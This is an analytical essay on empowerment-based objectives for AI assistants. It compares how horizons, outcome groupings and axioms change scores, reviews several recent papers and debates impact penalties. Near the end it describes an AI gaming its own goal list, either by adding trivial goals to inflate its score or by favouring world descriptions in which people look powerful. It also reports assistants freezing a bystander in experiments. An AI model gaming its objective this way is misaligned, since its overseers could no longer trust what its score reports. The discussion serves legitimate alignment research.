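Suppose someone chooses a button or a branch now and makes random choices for the next two months. The panel scores 0 bits at three months, because the lighting depends only on the last button pressed. The course scores 1 bit, because one can tell from the final occupation which branch the person took first. The panel led by 4 bits to 3 before and now trails by 0 to 1, though the horizon, buttons and outcomes are the same.

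A random stopping time has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, the panel scores less than 0.1 bits for someone who presses buttons at random, and the course scores about 1 bit. Giving more credit to choices with lasting effects is reasonable, but the panel loses credit even though the person could change the lighting at any time.

The scores also become much smaller when only the first move is a choice and the later moves are random. On Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, a person who chooses all three moves can reach 25 cells, which is 4.64 bits of empowerment. If the person chooses only the first move, the score is 0.71 bits.

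*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines its measure using the whole sequence of actions and the way people actually behave. However, its estimation procedure varies only the first move and then has everyone move at random. The simulated people in the experiments plan efficient routes to their goals, so the assistant optimises a score based on behaviour unlike its user's.

Effective empowerment also depends on how an agent chooses its moves. When Song and colleagues stopped instructing an AI agent to reason in writing before each move, its effective empowerment on a grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits. The grid and the available moves were the same, but the agent used them less well.

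### A theoretical case for a long horizon

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theoretical reason to look far ahead. It considers people whose rewards are equally likely to favour any state, in a world where every state remains reachable. For a discount factor close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is total effective empowerment over time, J is the person's average reward across the possible reward functions, β is how reliably they choose what serves their reward, and e is about 2.718. For a given β, more effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward.

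The proof shows that, over a very long horizon, effective empowerment comes closer to measuring how much a person's actions reveal their goal than how much control they have over events. The direct effect of a single action fades by the far future. The action still carries information about that future, but only because it reveals which reward the person is pursuing, and the same reward will guide their later actions.

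The guarantee also depends on the assumption about how rewards are distributed. The researchers say that other distributions would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. A designer who lengthens the horizon because of this theorem therefore still has to judge what goals people might have.

The researchers also warn that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. They don't want an assistant to discourage a couple from having a child because a child would leave them with fewer choices of holiday. The settings determine how large this conflict is. A child lowers the score if the assistant counts holiday destinations over the next year, but might raise it if the assistant counts family relationships over several decades.

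### What the systems count as an outcome

Measuring how widely final positions vary, as Du and colleagues did for their spacecraft, gives more weight to positions that are far apart. Suppose one option lets someone reach either end of a ten-metre line, and another lets them reach any of eleven points spaced a metre apart along it. If all reachable points are equally likely, the variance is 25 for the first option and 10 for the second, so the first scores higher. Counting points instead ranks the second option higher, with 3.46 bits against 1 bit for the first.

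Variance also can't distinguish a pilot's control from random buffeting. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. They claimed only that it was fast and good enough to help, not that it measured empowerment accurately.

In a study with 20 players, the landing rate rose from 17% to 33% when the software co-pilot's training included this score. Players also rated their control higher with this co-pilot, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the co-pilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the sideways thrusters. The score counted where the craft could end up and did not measure whether the thrusters obeyed the pilot.

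The programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* writes only fairly predictable text. During training, a language model estimates the probability of what a programmer wrote next. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation with

−log₂(probability) < η,

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. A higher threshold lets the assistant write more before it stops.

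This method treats every difference in the text as a different outcome. If an unusual variable name and a choice between two algorithms are equally hard to predict, the method gives them equal weight, although most programmers would care more about the algorithm. Predictability can also be a poor guide to importance when a choice is routine for most people but matters to a particular person.

Even so, the assistant worked well. With one of the assistant models, a simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 competition problems, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. Its suggestions averaged 44 characters, about half the length of the other assistant's.

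To decide when two pieces of text describe the same situation, Song and colleagues used a neural network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar numbers. They checked the results against exact calculations on grids and a disk-moving puzzle. When they reworded the descriptions, simple counting treated each wording as a new state and had typical errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for their method. Merging states that differ only in wording corrects a factual mistake and requires no judgment about what matters.

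On realistic websites, they had no exact answers to check the scores against, so they compared the scores with how well agents completed tasks. The two were strongly correlated on three of the four types of website. But in tasks on a copy of Reddit, one model left for outside websites in 40% of its attempts, and its empowerment score stayed high while it failed the tasks.

In a customer-service test involving a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because their varied invalid requests produced varied error messages. These messages inflated the score much as the board of useless switches did. Song and colleagues could recognise the problem because they knew the agents' task. They recommend using empowerment alongside measures of task success, but an assistant that knows nothing about its user's goals could not check its score this way.

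*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* counts only a person's final position, so its score can miss the importance of a particular place. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The bystander could never reach it, but the score weights that square the same as any other.

### Freezing a bystander

The same experiments suggest that assumptions about other people's actions can matter as much as assumptions about the user's. In one condition, the assistant could move any box and could also freeze the bystander for three steps. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that inferred the user's goal and helped with it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of 100 random layouts, and one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%.

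The researchers suggest that the empowerment score removed the incentive to freeze the bystander because it assumed that the bystander would move at random. The assistant's predictions already included these movements, so it didn't treat them as interference. The researchers suggest that the other assistant treated the same movements as noise that got in the way of the user's goal.

This explanation may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption. Someone who moves at random can still block the user's path, so freezing them could raise the user's score. The researchers don't report a direct test, which would keep the empowerment objective but replace the random bystander in the calculation with one who plans a route. If their explanation is correct, a simplification in the model protected the bystander, and a more realistic model might make the assistant behave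 worse.

### What the researchers varied

Du and colleagues trained the spacecraft with weights on empowerment from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. This shows how much empowerment should count relative to the other rewards in that game, but not which horizon or grouping to use.

Their grid experiments compared two ways of scoring outcomes. When blocks trapped the person in a corner, an assistant that counted final arrangements always succeeded, and the person took 5.2 steps on average. With the variance score, the assistant succeeded 99% of the time, but the person took 8.8 steps. With an assistant that chose correctly between two possible goals, the person took 4.4 steps. The choice of score therefore affected the number of steps much more than the success rate.

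*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tests an assistant that ignores future empowerment and finds that it does far worse than one that plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.9. The test varies how much weight the assistant gives to future empowerment, but not the horizon over which empowerment is measured.

The programming assistant used a threshold of 0.32 in the simulations and 4 in the study with people. A continuation needs a probability of at least 80% at a threshold of 0.32, but only about 6% at a threshold of 4. The researchers chose the higher value after a pilot study in which people tended to prefer it. This is a sensible way to choose, but it relies on users' preferences and not on empowerment alone. The paper doesn't report how the main results change with the threshold.

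Song and colleagues compared several text-processing networks in games with known answers, so they could judge accuracy. The choice of network affected accuracy, and a small network sometimes did best. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* varies the assistant's abilities and objective but uses a three-step horizon throughout.

None of these studies varies the horizon, the person's actions and the state grouping together. Klyubin and colleagues came closer in a box experiment published in 2005. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box, but kept the horizon at five steps.

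Varying one setting at a time can miss a reversal. Suppose a designer starts with a five-month horizon, all sixteen buttons, and occupation as the only difference that counts. In the table of twelve settings, the course stays ahead after any single change. But the panel moves ahead if the designer both shortens the horizon to three months and counts every difference.

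## Ranking outcomes only where all settings agree

A designer who can't defend any single setting could list the reasonable ones and rank situations only where they all agree. One situation ranks at least as high as another if it gives the person at least as much empowerment under every setting on the list. If two settings order a pair of situations oppositely, the pair stays unranked, so the ranking is partial.

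The lighting panel and the training course stay unranked against each other, because each scores higher under some of the twelve settings tried earlier. But a panel with seventeen scenes ranks at least as high as the same panel with sixteen, because the extra scene doesn't lower the score under any of those settings.

### When one situation contains another

The larger panel never scores lower because its user can bring about everything the smaller panel allows. In a world without chance, this alone proves the point for every way of grouping states, because adding outcomes to a set never reduces the number of groups it covers.

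When outcomes involve chance, each plan gives a probability to every later state. The person can also choose between plans by tossing a coin, which mixes their probabilities. The reachable set is all the distributions the person can produce, including these mixtures. Suppose the reachable set of situation X contains that of situation Y, and let f be any grouping.

In Y, let A be the plan the person picks when they behave in the way that carries the most information into the grouped outcome f(S). In X, the person can imitate this. They pick A with the same probabilities as before, then carry out whichever plan B, or random mixture of plans, produces the same distribution of outcomes that A produced in Y. The link between A and the outcome is then the same as in Y. Since A affects the outcome only through B, the data-processing inequality gives

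I(B; f(S)) ≥ I(A; f(S)) = empowerment in Y under f.

Empowerment in X is the maximum over all ways of choosing B, so it is at least as high. The argument does not depend on f, so it holds for every grouping.

Ji and colleagues prove a geometric version, in which empowerment is the radius of the reachable set. The radius is the greatest distance, measured by relative entropy, from any point in the set to the best-placed centre, so adding points can't shrink it.

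The inclusion must hold separately for each horizon and action set on the list. Someone who has just taken out a loan may have more within reach after a month but less after a year, so a list with both horizons could leave the loan unranked.

### When neither contains the other

Inclusion fails for the two faulty panels described earlier because neither can imitate the other. The first slips to the next scene half the time, so it can't give any scene the 60% chance that the second gives the chosen one. The second lights a random scene the rest of the time, so it can't rule any scene out.

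The first panel has more empowerment if every scene counts. If a designer separates one favourite scene from all the others, the second panel has more, with 0.327 bits compared with 0.322 for the first.

Whenever Y offers a distribution p that X can't produce, some set of preferences ranks Y above X. The reachable set of X is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A flat boundary can therefore separate it from p, as a sheet of card can separate a ball from a point outside it. The tilt of the boundary supplies a value u(s) for each state such that

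Σ p(s)u(s) > Σ q(s)u(s) for every q that X can produce.

Someone with those values would do better in Y. With the faulty panels, this could be someone who wants one particular scene.

*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) proves a matching result about sending messages. One channel can imitate another by randomising its inputs if and only if it gives at least as good a chance of decoding the message correctly, for every set of messages, every prior over them and every decoding rule. If the messages are goals and the decoding rule lists which outcomes satisfy which goal, inclusion means that the person is at least as likely to attain their goal, whatever the prior over goals. This reading covers a single choice in which each outcome satisfies one goal.

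Groupings of outcomes agree on a ranking more often than preferences do. In a world without chance, situation X has at least as much empowerment as situation Y under every grouping exactly when X can reach every outcome Y can, or Y leads to one outcome whatever the person does. Otherwise, a designer can separate one outcome that only Y reaches from all the others, which gives Y 1 bit and X zero. The second case can produce uncomfortable rankings. Someone whose only option is to become a nurse scores zero under every grouping, so a choice between two dim lamps ranks at least as high, even if that person has always wanted to be a nurse.

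### Swapping the labels on outcomes

Inclusion can fail for uninteresting reasons. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) points out that changing something an agent can't affect shifts its whole reachable set without changing which actions carry the most information. If the state of the world includes the weather, a panel has no outcomes in common between a rainy day and a dry one. A designer could match each rainy outcome with its dry counterpart before comparing them.

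But matching needs limits. *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) describes an older ordering, due to Shannon, that allows changes to a channel's outputs as well as its inputs. On that ordering, a lamp's sixteen scenes contain eight occupations, because two people could agree that "Harvest" stands for "nurse". This makes sense for messages, but agreeing on that code doesn't let anyone work as a nurse.

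The theorem behind POWER, the average-reward measure discussed earlier, also allows relabelling. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that if one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most ways of assigning rewards, though not for all. This lets the designer rank more pairs, but only by treating a lighting scene as a fair substitute for an occupation.

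### Oberman's two layers

Oberman's August 2026 paper on AI systems that can only give advice builds its definition of power on inclusion. For each policy a person could follow, it records the share of discounted time they would spend in each state and what they would do there. The set of all such records is the feasible set, F. The first layer of the definition ranks state x at least as high as state x′ when

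F(x) ⊇ F(x′),

which is equivalent to the prior-free comparison described earlier, where x must be at least as good as x′ for every possible reward. Many pairs stay unranked, such as a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere.

A second layer assigns numbers to feasible sets, which requires an added assumption, such as a prior or a particular utility function. Any scoring rule whose score never falls when the set grows agrees with the first layer on every pair that layer ranks, so the choice of rule matters only for the pairs it leaves unranked.

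The first layer avoids a goal prior but not the other settings, because the feasible set depends on a discount factor, a list of actions and a description of states. Taken literally, the definition also never ranks one starting state above a different one, because someone who wants to spend as much time as possible in x′ does strictly better by starting there than by travelling to it from x. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the starting moment, as POWER does, or by comparing the same state before and after some change.

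Oberman's own results are comparisons of the second kind. They concern the value a person can guarantee if they follow an AI's advice a fraction ε of the time and that advice is as harmful as possible. For every utility function, a higher ε never raises the guaranteed value, provided that the AI can recommend anything the person might have done anyway and the person's own choices don't depend on the advice. In the paper's smallest example, the right choice is worth 1 each round and the guarantee is 1 − ε. The guarantee is the same even if the AI always recommends the right choice, because the person couldn't fully protect themselves if it stopped.

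Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power:

- It needs no prior over rewards.
- It tracks the ability to steer events, and not good luck.
- An AI has zero power if its messages have no effect, and as much as an AI acting directly if the person always complies.
- Subtracting one value from another gives a meaningful loss, the gap between what the person could originally attain and what they attain now.

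POWER fails the first two requirements because it uses a prior and is high in a state that gives the agent large rewards whatever the agent does. Empowerment meets those two but fails the last, because a loss in bits doesn't show what the person can still attain, judged by their own values. The inclusion ranking meets every requirement it can express, but it can't give a single number for the loss.

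The complaint about luck also seems to apply to Oberman's guaranteed value, since an unearned pension would raise what a person can guarantee without making them any more able to steer.

Some measures of a person's power also fall outside the two-layer scheme. Effective empowerment can drop when someone gains options, as it did with the duplicate buttons. Individual power, the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, can also drop this way when people make mistakes. With the earlier menu formula, b = 3 and z = 2, a panel of nineteen scenes scores 2.40 bits, and adding twenty-one scenes lowers the score to 2.21. Oberman allows for such measures only if they respect the inclusion ranking, which individual power does for people who always choose correctly.

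### Death and total paralysis

A dead person can't affect anything, so their empowerment is zero for every horizon, action set and grouping of outcomes. Since empowerment can't be negative, nothing ranks below death. Being alive can tie with death under some settings, for example if the only outcomes that count are kinds of weather, which the person can't affect.

Someone who is already dead scores zero, but a person who will certainly die next month can still write a will today. Choosing among three heirs gives them 1.58 bits of influence over the world three months from now. An assistant that checks only for a score of zero could therefore fail to notice that a plan is fatal. Comparing the plan with a safe one works better, because someone who survives can usually give their property away too.

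Individual power doesn't always rank death last. It counts how likely each goal is to come about, even if the person does nothing to bring it about. Suppose two of a person's possible goals are that their children thrive and that their garden survives. If both will happen without the person, these two goals alone give 1 bit after the person's death. A living person who could attain only one of the two would get zero bits from the pair.

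Permanent, total paralysis also scores zero if only effects on the outside world count. If a designer counts thoughts as actions and memories as outcomes, someone who can't move or signal can still choose which poem to recite in their head, so they score above a dead person. This seems right, but few models of the world include a person's memories.

Small changes in the person's condition can change the score greatly. If the person can blink, they can choose among 1,024 instructions with ten yes-or-no answers, which gives a score of up to 10 bits if the people around them carry the instructions out. If the paralysis comes from an anaesthetic, the score is zero over a one-hour horizon and normal over a one-month horizon.

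### Confinement, exile and loss of political voice

A loss that removes some of a person's plans and leaves the results of the rest unchanged doesn't raise their empowerment under any setting. But if it also gives them new options, the settings will usually disagree, unless the person ends up with no influence.

Whether confinement can be ranked depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the switchboard example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a robot blocks the rooms and turns on the useless switches. This raises the score if whole paths count and lowers it if only the person's final location counts, so the two arrangements are unranked. If the robot could instead open the rooms and leave the switches working, the person would have 804 possible paths, or 9.65 bits, including all the paths from both of the other arrangements. Compared with that, blocking the rooms would only remove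 paths, so it would not raise the score under any grouping.

Exile works in the same way. Suppose a person can live in any of four towns at home or four abroad, and the government then expels them. Their score falls from 3 bits to 2 if each town counts separately, and from 1 bit to zero if the towns are grouped only into home and abroad. The score doesn't rise under any grouping. But if the government had never let them leave, exile replaces four home towns with four foreign ones, and the groupings no longer agree on whether the score falls. They may also disagree if exiles have rights abroad that visitors lack, such as the right to work.

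Losing the vote is also a pure loss, because a person who has the vote can always choose not to use it. But the measured loss can be tiny. If one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an evenly balanced election between two candidates, it gives the voter less than a trillionth of a bit of influence over the result. If a government took away the vote but added a seventeenth scene to the person's lighting panel, their score would rise by almost 0.09 bits when every difference counts. The exchange is unranked because the score would fall if only the election result counted.

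Political voice includes more than voting, and someone who can organise a campaign may have far more influence to lose than someone who can only vote. A measure that scores each person separately will also miss how much a whole population loses when nobody can vote any more.

### Acting on a partial ranking

A partial ranking does not determine what an assistant should do about the panel and the course. The assistant could ask the person, which is the obvious answer here, or use a score from Oberman's second layer. It could also leave things as they are, but this favours the person's current situation.

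*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions using a measure of power as a constraint, for example by forbidding an AI to let the measure fall below its starting level, but warns that sometimes no available action will satisfy such a rule. A partial ranking allows two versions of the rule, and neither works well alone. If the person's new situation must rank at least as high as the old one, the assistant can hardly do anything, because almost every action closes off some outcome. If the new situation must only not rank lower, the rule allows the assistant to replace open rooms with a board of switches.

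The permissive version can allow a pure loss in two steps. Suppose someone can train as a nurse, an electrician or a plumber. The assistant replaces this with a choice between two lighting scenes, then replaces the scenes with a choice between nurse and electrician. Both changes are unranked, so both are allowed, but the person has lost the option of plumbing and gained nothing. An assistant could avoid this by comparing each new situation with all the earlier ones, not only the latest.

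A designer might want to apply the strict rule only to severe losses, but which losses count as severe again depends on the settings. Suppose confinement reduces the towns a person can live in from eight to one. If the measure counts only which town they live in, the score falls from 3 bits to zero. If it also counts which ten letters they write on a notepad, the score falls from 50 bits to 47. Both settings show a loss, but a rule against losing more than half of one's empowerment would forbid the confinement under the first setting and permit it under the second.

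### Which settings to admit

The list of admissible settings is itself a choice. If it includes every conceivable grouping of outcomes, almost no real loss will count as a loss under all of them. For example, a prisoner can decide whether to raise a hand in cell 14 tonight, and a free person across town can't. A grouping that distinguishes only whether that hand is raised gives the prisoner 1 bit and the free person zero.

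Hardly anyone would object to leaving that grouping out, but other exclusions are more contentious. If a designer drops the settings in the earlier table that count every difference, the remaining six all put the course ahead of the panel, so the two can now be ranked. By dropping those settings, the designer has decided that differences in lighting don't matter in this comparison.

Adding judgments about what is better can also rank more pairs. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) describes each life open to a person as a list of achievements. One set of lives dominates another if, for every life in the second set, the first offers one that is at least as good in every respect. Three excellent options can then rank above three gruesome ones, even though the two sets have equal empowerment. Someone has to choose the achievements and say which direction is better for each,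 but doesn't have to decide how much health is worth in income. Some pairs still can't be compared, such as a set that offers better health and a set that offers a higher income.

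## Choosing the settings openly

A designer could instead pick one setting, admit that the choice involves value judgments, and argue for them. Heitzig and Potham do much of this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the August 2026 paper on individual power. They list properties that a measure of a person's power ought to have and derive the formulas that satisfy them, so a critic can see which property to dispute.

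### From goals to capabilities

Each goal in the goal family, the list of possible goals, is a set of states of the world. For example, "work as a nurse" is the set of all states in which the person works as a nurse. The main requirement for the family is that every state belongs to at least one goal.

From its model of the person's behaviour, the AI calculates their capability C for each goal, working backwards from the end of the period:

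- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If the period is over and the goal doesn't hold, C is 0.
- Otherwise, C is the person's discount factor γₕ times the average value of C one step later.

This makes C a discounted probability of success. With γₕ = 0.9 per month, a goal the person is certain to reach in three months has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Heitzig and Potham state six axioms for capability, but these determine only the general shape of the last rule. They considered stronger axioms, found them hard to defend or cumbersome to state, and decided it was more honest to make a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest formula.

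That choice affects how much the distant future counts. If y is the average capability one month later, the paper's rule sets current capability at 0.9y, but the six axioms would also allow 9y/(9 + y). Both rules assign a capability of 0.9 to a goal that can be reached with certainty in one month. If the goal is two years away, the paper's rule gives 0.08 and the other gives 0.27.

### What the axioms force

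Seven more axioms govern how to combine the capabilities into one score:

1. The score depends on how many goals have each capability, and not on which goals they are.
2. It rises smoothly when any capability rises.
3. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher.
4. Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing.
5. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
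6. Multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a general delay would, doesn't change the ranking.
7. If a person's life has two parts that don't affect each other, and each goal combines a goal from each part, the scores of the parts add up.

The first four imply that the score is an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C), with one term for each goal. The fifth makes f curve upwards. The sixth leaves three kinds of function: positive powers, negative powers and logarithms. The last two have no value at zero, which is the capability of an unattainable goal, so f must be a positive power Cᶻ. Because f curves upwards, z must be greater than 1. The seventh axiom then forces a logarithm. The sum over all pairs of goals equals the product of the two separate sums, and a logarithm turns that product into an addition. In bits, the result is

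individual power = log₂ Σ Cᶻ, with z > 1.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", so deriving it is an improvement. The logarithm doesn't change rankings for one person at one moment, because it preserves order.

The first axiom involves the largest value judgment. It counts "become a nurse" and "have scene 9 in the living room" equally if both are on the list. When a person can attain k goals immediately and with certainty, the score is log₂ k, which ranks situations by a simple count, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms do. The derivation therefore can't settle whether the lighting panel or the training course is better for someone, because the answer depends on which goals the designer put on the list.

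People could also reject the fifth axiom. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of becoming a nurse if they try to, and a 40% chance of becoming an electrician if they try that instead. Under the axiom, changing these chances to 90% and 10% raises their individual power, although the average is still 50%. Someone who would hate to be shut out of either career might prefer the original chances. Heitzig and Potham require the opposite between people: moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total.

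### Setting the exponent to 2

The axioms allow any z above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Suppose exactly one of k goals will come about, and none holds at the start. If the person can choose which one, they have log₂ k bits. If the same goal comes about whatever they do, they have zero. If chance picks one of the k goals whatever they do, with equal probability, they have

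log₂ (k × (1/k)ᶻ) = (1 − z) log₂ k.

They interpret the first case as the person having all the power and the last as nature having all of it, so the two scores should be equally far from zero. This happens only when z = 2. With that setting and sixteen lighting scenes, the three scores would be 4, 0 and −4 bits. They add that z = 2 also simplifies a related formula and connects the measure to an established kind of entropy.

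The neat symmetry is no reason to think that 2 is the right value for anyone's life. It's hard to say why lighting that changes at random should be exactly as bad as a working panel is good.

The exact value of the exponent z can change which option ranks higher. Suppose an assistant can either guarantee a person their choice of two careers or give them a 60% chance of success in whichever of six careers they try. At z = 2, the sum Σ Cᶻ is 2 for the two careers and 2.16 for the six, so the six rank higher. At z = 3, the sums are 2 and 1.30, so the two rank higher. The exponent also changes the best size for a menu, as described earlier.

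The exponent z affects rankings even when nothing is uncertain, because a certain goal n months away contributes γₕᶻⁿ to the sum. Suppose the list contains the panel's sixteen scenes, each available in one month, and the 32 occupations at the end of a five-month course. With γₕ = 0.9 and z = 1.5, the course leads 14.5 to 13.7. With z = 2, the panel leads 13.0 to 11.2. A designer who raises z to reward reliability therefore also makes the AI less patient on the person's behalf.

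### The remaining parameters

To guide an AI, the measure also has to combine a person's power at different times and in different possible futures. Heitzig and Potham label six parameters as normative. Besides γₕ and z, these are the AI's own discount factor γᵣ and three that express aversion to inequality between people, to uneven power over time, and to uncertainty. When there is only one person, the first two aversions act only through their product, c. The AI's objective is then

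long-term power = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−c I(t)))^ρ],

where I(t) is individual power at time t, ρ is the aversion to uncertainty, and E is the average over possible futures.

Months with little power contribute most to the sum, so the objective favours steady power. With c and ρ both equal to 1 and almost no discounting, someone with 2 bits of power in each of two months scores 1 bit, while someone with 4 bits in the first month and none in the second scores about −0.1 bits.

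The axioms would also permit an objective that ignores such swings or even rewards them. Heitzig and Potham choose aversion because they want the AI to smooth out a person's power and reduce uncertainty. These value judgments are open and reasonable. But Heitzig and Potham also point out that setting ρ to 1 makes the objective easier to compute, and a busy designer could easily choose that value without asking how cautious the AI should be.

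Another number sets how strictly the AI maximises the objective. Heitzig and Potham advise against full maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

### Goals in many versions

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the goal family can distort the score, because some goals come in many more versions than others and some are much broader. Suppose the list contains sixteen scenes and eight occupations, all attainable with certainty and without delay. The panel then gives 4 bits and the course 3. If the designer lists each occupation in three versions, for day shifts, night shifts and part-time work, and graduates can have any of them, the course gives log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, which is more than the panel gives.

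A broad goal such as "do useful work" has the reverse problem. It counts once, however many different kinds of work would satisfy it.

As a remedy, an appendix to the paper proposes making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. If only one path leads to each state, individual power then satisfies

2^I(s) = 1 + γₕᶻ Σ P(s′)ᶻ 2^I(s′),

where the sum covers the possible next states s′, and P(s′) is the chance of reaching s′ when the person aims for it. If several paths lead to the same state, the formula still works, but it treats each path as a separate goal.

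With almost no discounting, the panel has 1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,369 possible paths of up to three months, including the path of no steps, and scores 12.1 bits. The course has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 and scores 3.9 bits. The panel leads at every horizon, as it did with the earlier whole-path score. But if the designer's model records only the month and the person's occupation, the panel has one path of each length, four in all, and scores 2 bits, so the course leads.

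So the remedy returns the choice to the state grouping, but it also makes the score depend on the length of a time step. The person in the last example has no choices and scores 2 bits only because three more months will pass. If the model counted thirteen weeks instead, the same person would score 3.8 bits.

Adding a detail that nobody controls can lower the score. Over a single month with z = 2, the panel scores 4.1 bits. If the model also includes whether it rains on the last day, which has a 50% chance, each scene splits into a rainy goal and a dry one, and the person can attain each only half the time. The score falls to 3.2 bits, although the person's control over the lighting is the same. Ordinary empowerment would be 4 bits whether or not the model includes rain.

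Heitzig and Potham decided against single-state goals in 2025, partly because the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements". The rain example supports that decision. Single-state goals still have the advantage that a designer can't adjust them without also changing the model the AI uses for its predictions. But a model can predict the lighting equally well with or without the weather, so a designer could change the goals without making those predictions worse.

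### When the AI can influence the list

If a designer chooses the wrong goal family, the mistake at least does not change, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising this kind of measure can game the choice of its own goal family. In November 2026 they announced a companion manuscript on the problem and an "architectural repair", but no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

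For example, an AI that can edit the list of goals could raise the score by adding easy ones, because each goal in the formula either increases the sum or leaves it unchanged. If someone can already attain eight goals with certainty, adding eight ways of making tea raises their score from 3 bits to 4 without helping them.

The editing can also be subtler. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive goals from what language models have learned about people, and they warn that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the world model could lead to "wishful thinking". An AI that helps train those language models could come to favour descriptions of the world in which people look powerful.

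Someone could prevent this by freezing the list of goals and not letting the AI change it. But people's goals change, and a list from ten years ago might leave out what a person now cares about most. Whoever updates the list then needs a way to tell a new human goal from one that only raises the score.

### Philosophers' lists and public reasoning

Individual power draws on Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. Researchers in that tradition have long disagreed about who should decide which capabilities count.

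The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, which she handed out at a 2004 lecture covered by The Pennsylvania Gazette. They include living a normal life span, moving about freely and safely, and being able to use one's mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Nussbaum derives the list from the requirements of human dignity and intends national constitutions to guarantee each capability up to a threshold. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes a capability as a combination of "internal formation with external possibility", so it depends on both a person's own development and their circumstances.

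An assistant with such a list would ignore the board of useless switches and would put a user's safety ahead of a seventeenth lighting scene. A philosopher would have made the main judgments, and a legislature might have approved them. But a list of minimum entitlements gives little guidance about people already above every threshold, and most choices like the one between the panel and the course probably concern such people. The designer would also have to translate phrases such as "secure from violence" into states of a model. Heitzig and Potham avoid such lists partly because they are hard to compile and require the AI to understand a great deal about what states mean.

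Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, declines to give a fixed list of capabilities. People assess capabilities for many purposes, from measuring poverty to judging human rights, and Sen thinks public discussion should select and weigh the relevant ones in each context. A final list would also not reflect later progress in people's understanding.

With this approach, a hospital assistant could have different settings from a home assistant, and the public could revise both sets. But the process would be slow, and a majority might give little weight to something that matters a great deal to a few people. Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, argues that even the procedure isn't neutral. Sen wants a process of reflection that doesn't assume in advance which lives are good, but Jansson thinks it can't avoid doing so.

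If an assistant serves one person, that person seems a better judge of the settings than a philosopher or the public, at least when the choice affects nobody else. Most users won't want to write a goal family, but they could answer a few questions about how much different parts of their lives matter to them.

### Learned weights and averages

The AI could also learn the weights from what people want, using the changing goal prior that Heitzig and Potham suggest. The designer would then set how quickly the AI forms beliefs about a person's goals and how quickly it unlearns them.

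This largely solves the problem of goals that come in many versions, because the three versions of each occupation would split that occupation's probability. The person also has more say, but only through the AI's interpretation of their behaviour. The designer loses part of empowerment's appeal, which was that a wrong guess about someone's wishes couldn't misdirect the machine.

A designer who prefers not to choose could average the scores over many settings, but the result would depend on which settings were included. Over the twelve settings tried earlier, the course averages 3 bits and the panel 1.5. Adding a "lighting only" grouping makes eighteen settings, over which both average 2 bits. Adding a twelve-month horizon to the original twelve instead raises the course's average to 5.25 bits and leaves the panel's at 1.5. The settings that produce large numbers affect the average most.

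Averaging makes a ranking less sensitive to any single setting, and unlike the partial ranking, it can compare every pair of options. But it also lets a large gain under one setting outweigh a loss under another, so better lighting could make up for fewer careers. Whoever lists the settings and chooses how much each one counts still makes the decision.

### Whether a few open judgments are enough

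Impact penalties discourage an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly argued that such a penalty can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work. For example, a penalty so large that the AI never acts is independent of values and safe, but it leaves the AI useless. Shah found the argument compelling but did not claim to have proved it. Alexander Turner, who had designed an impact penalty, replied that real catastrophes differ from harmless changes because they destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals.

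Shah's argument seems to apply to empowerment as well. Ranking situations only where all settings agree is the option most nearly free of values, but it gives an assistant no guidance on most choices. Counting every difference equally does give guidance, but it can lead the assistant to favour the board of switches. That is worse than a useless penalty, since an AI that maximises empowerment always has a reason to act. Turner's reply works well for death, which leaves a person with zero empowerment under every setting, but less well for losing a career or a vote, which can count as a large loss under one setting and a tiny one under another.

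On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who also designed an impact penalty, largely agreed with Shah's argument but didn't think the penalty had to be free of values. Human preferences could enter through the way the AI represents the world, or through weights on the options it preserves. These correspond closely to the state grouping and the goal prior.

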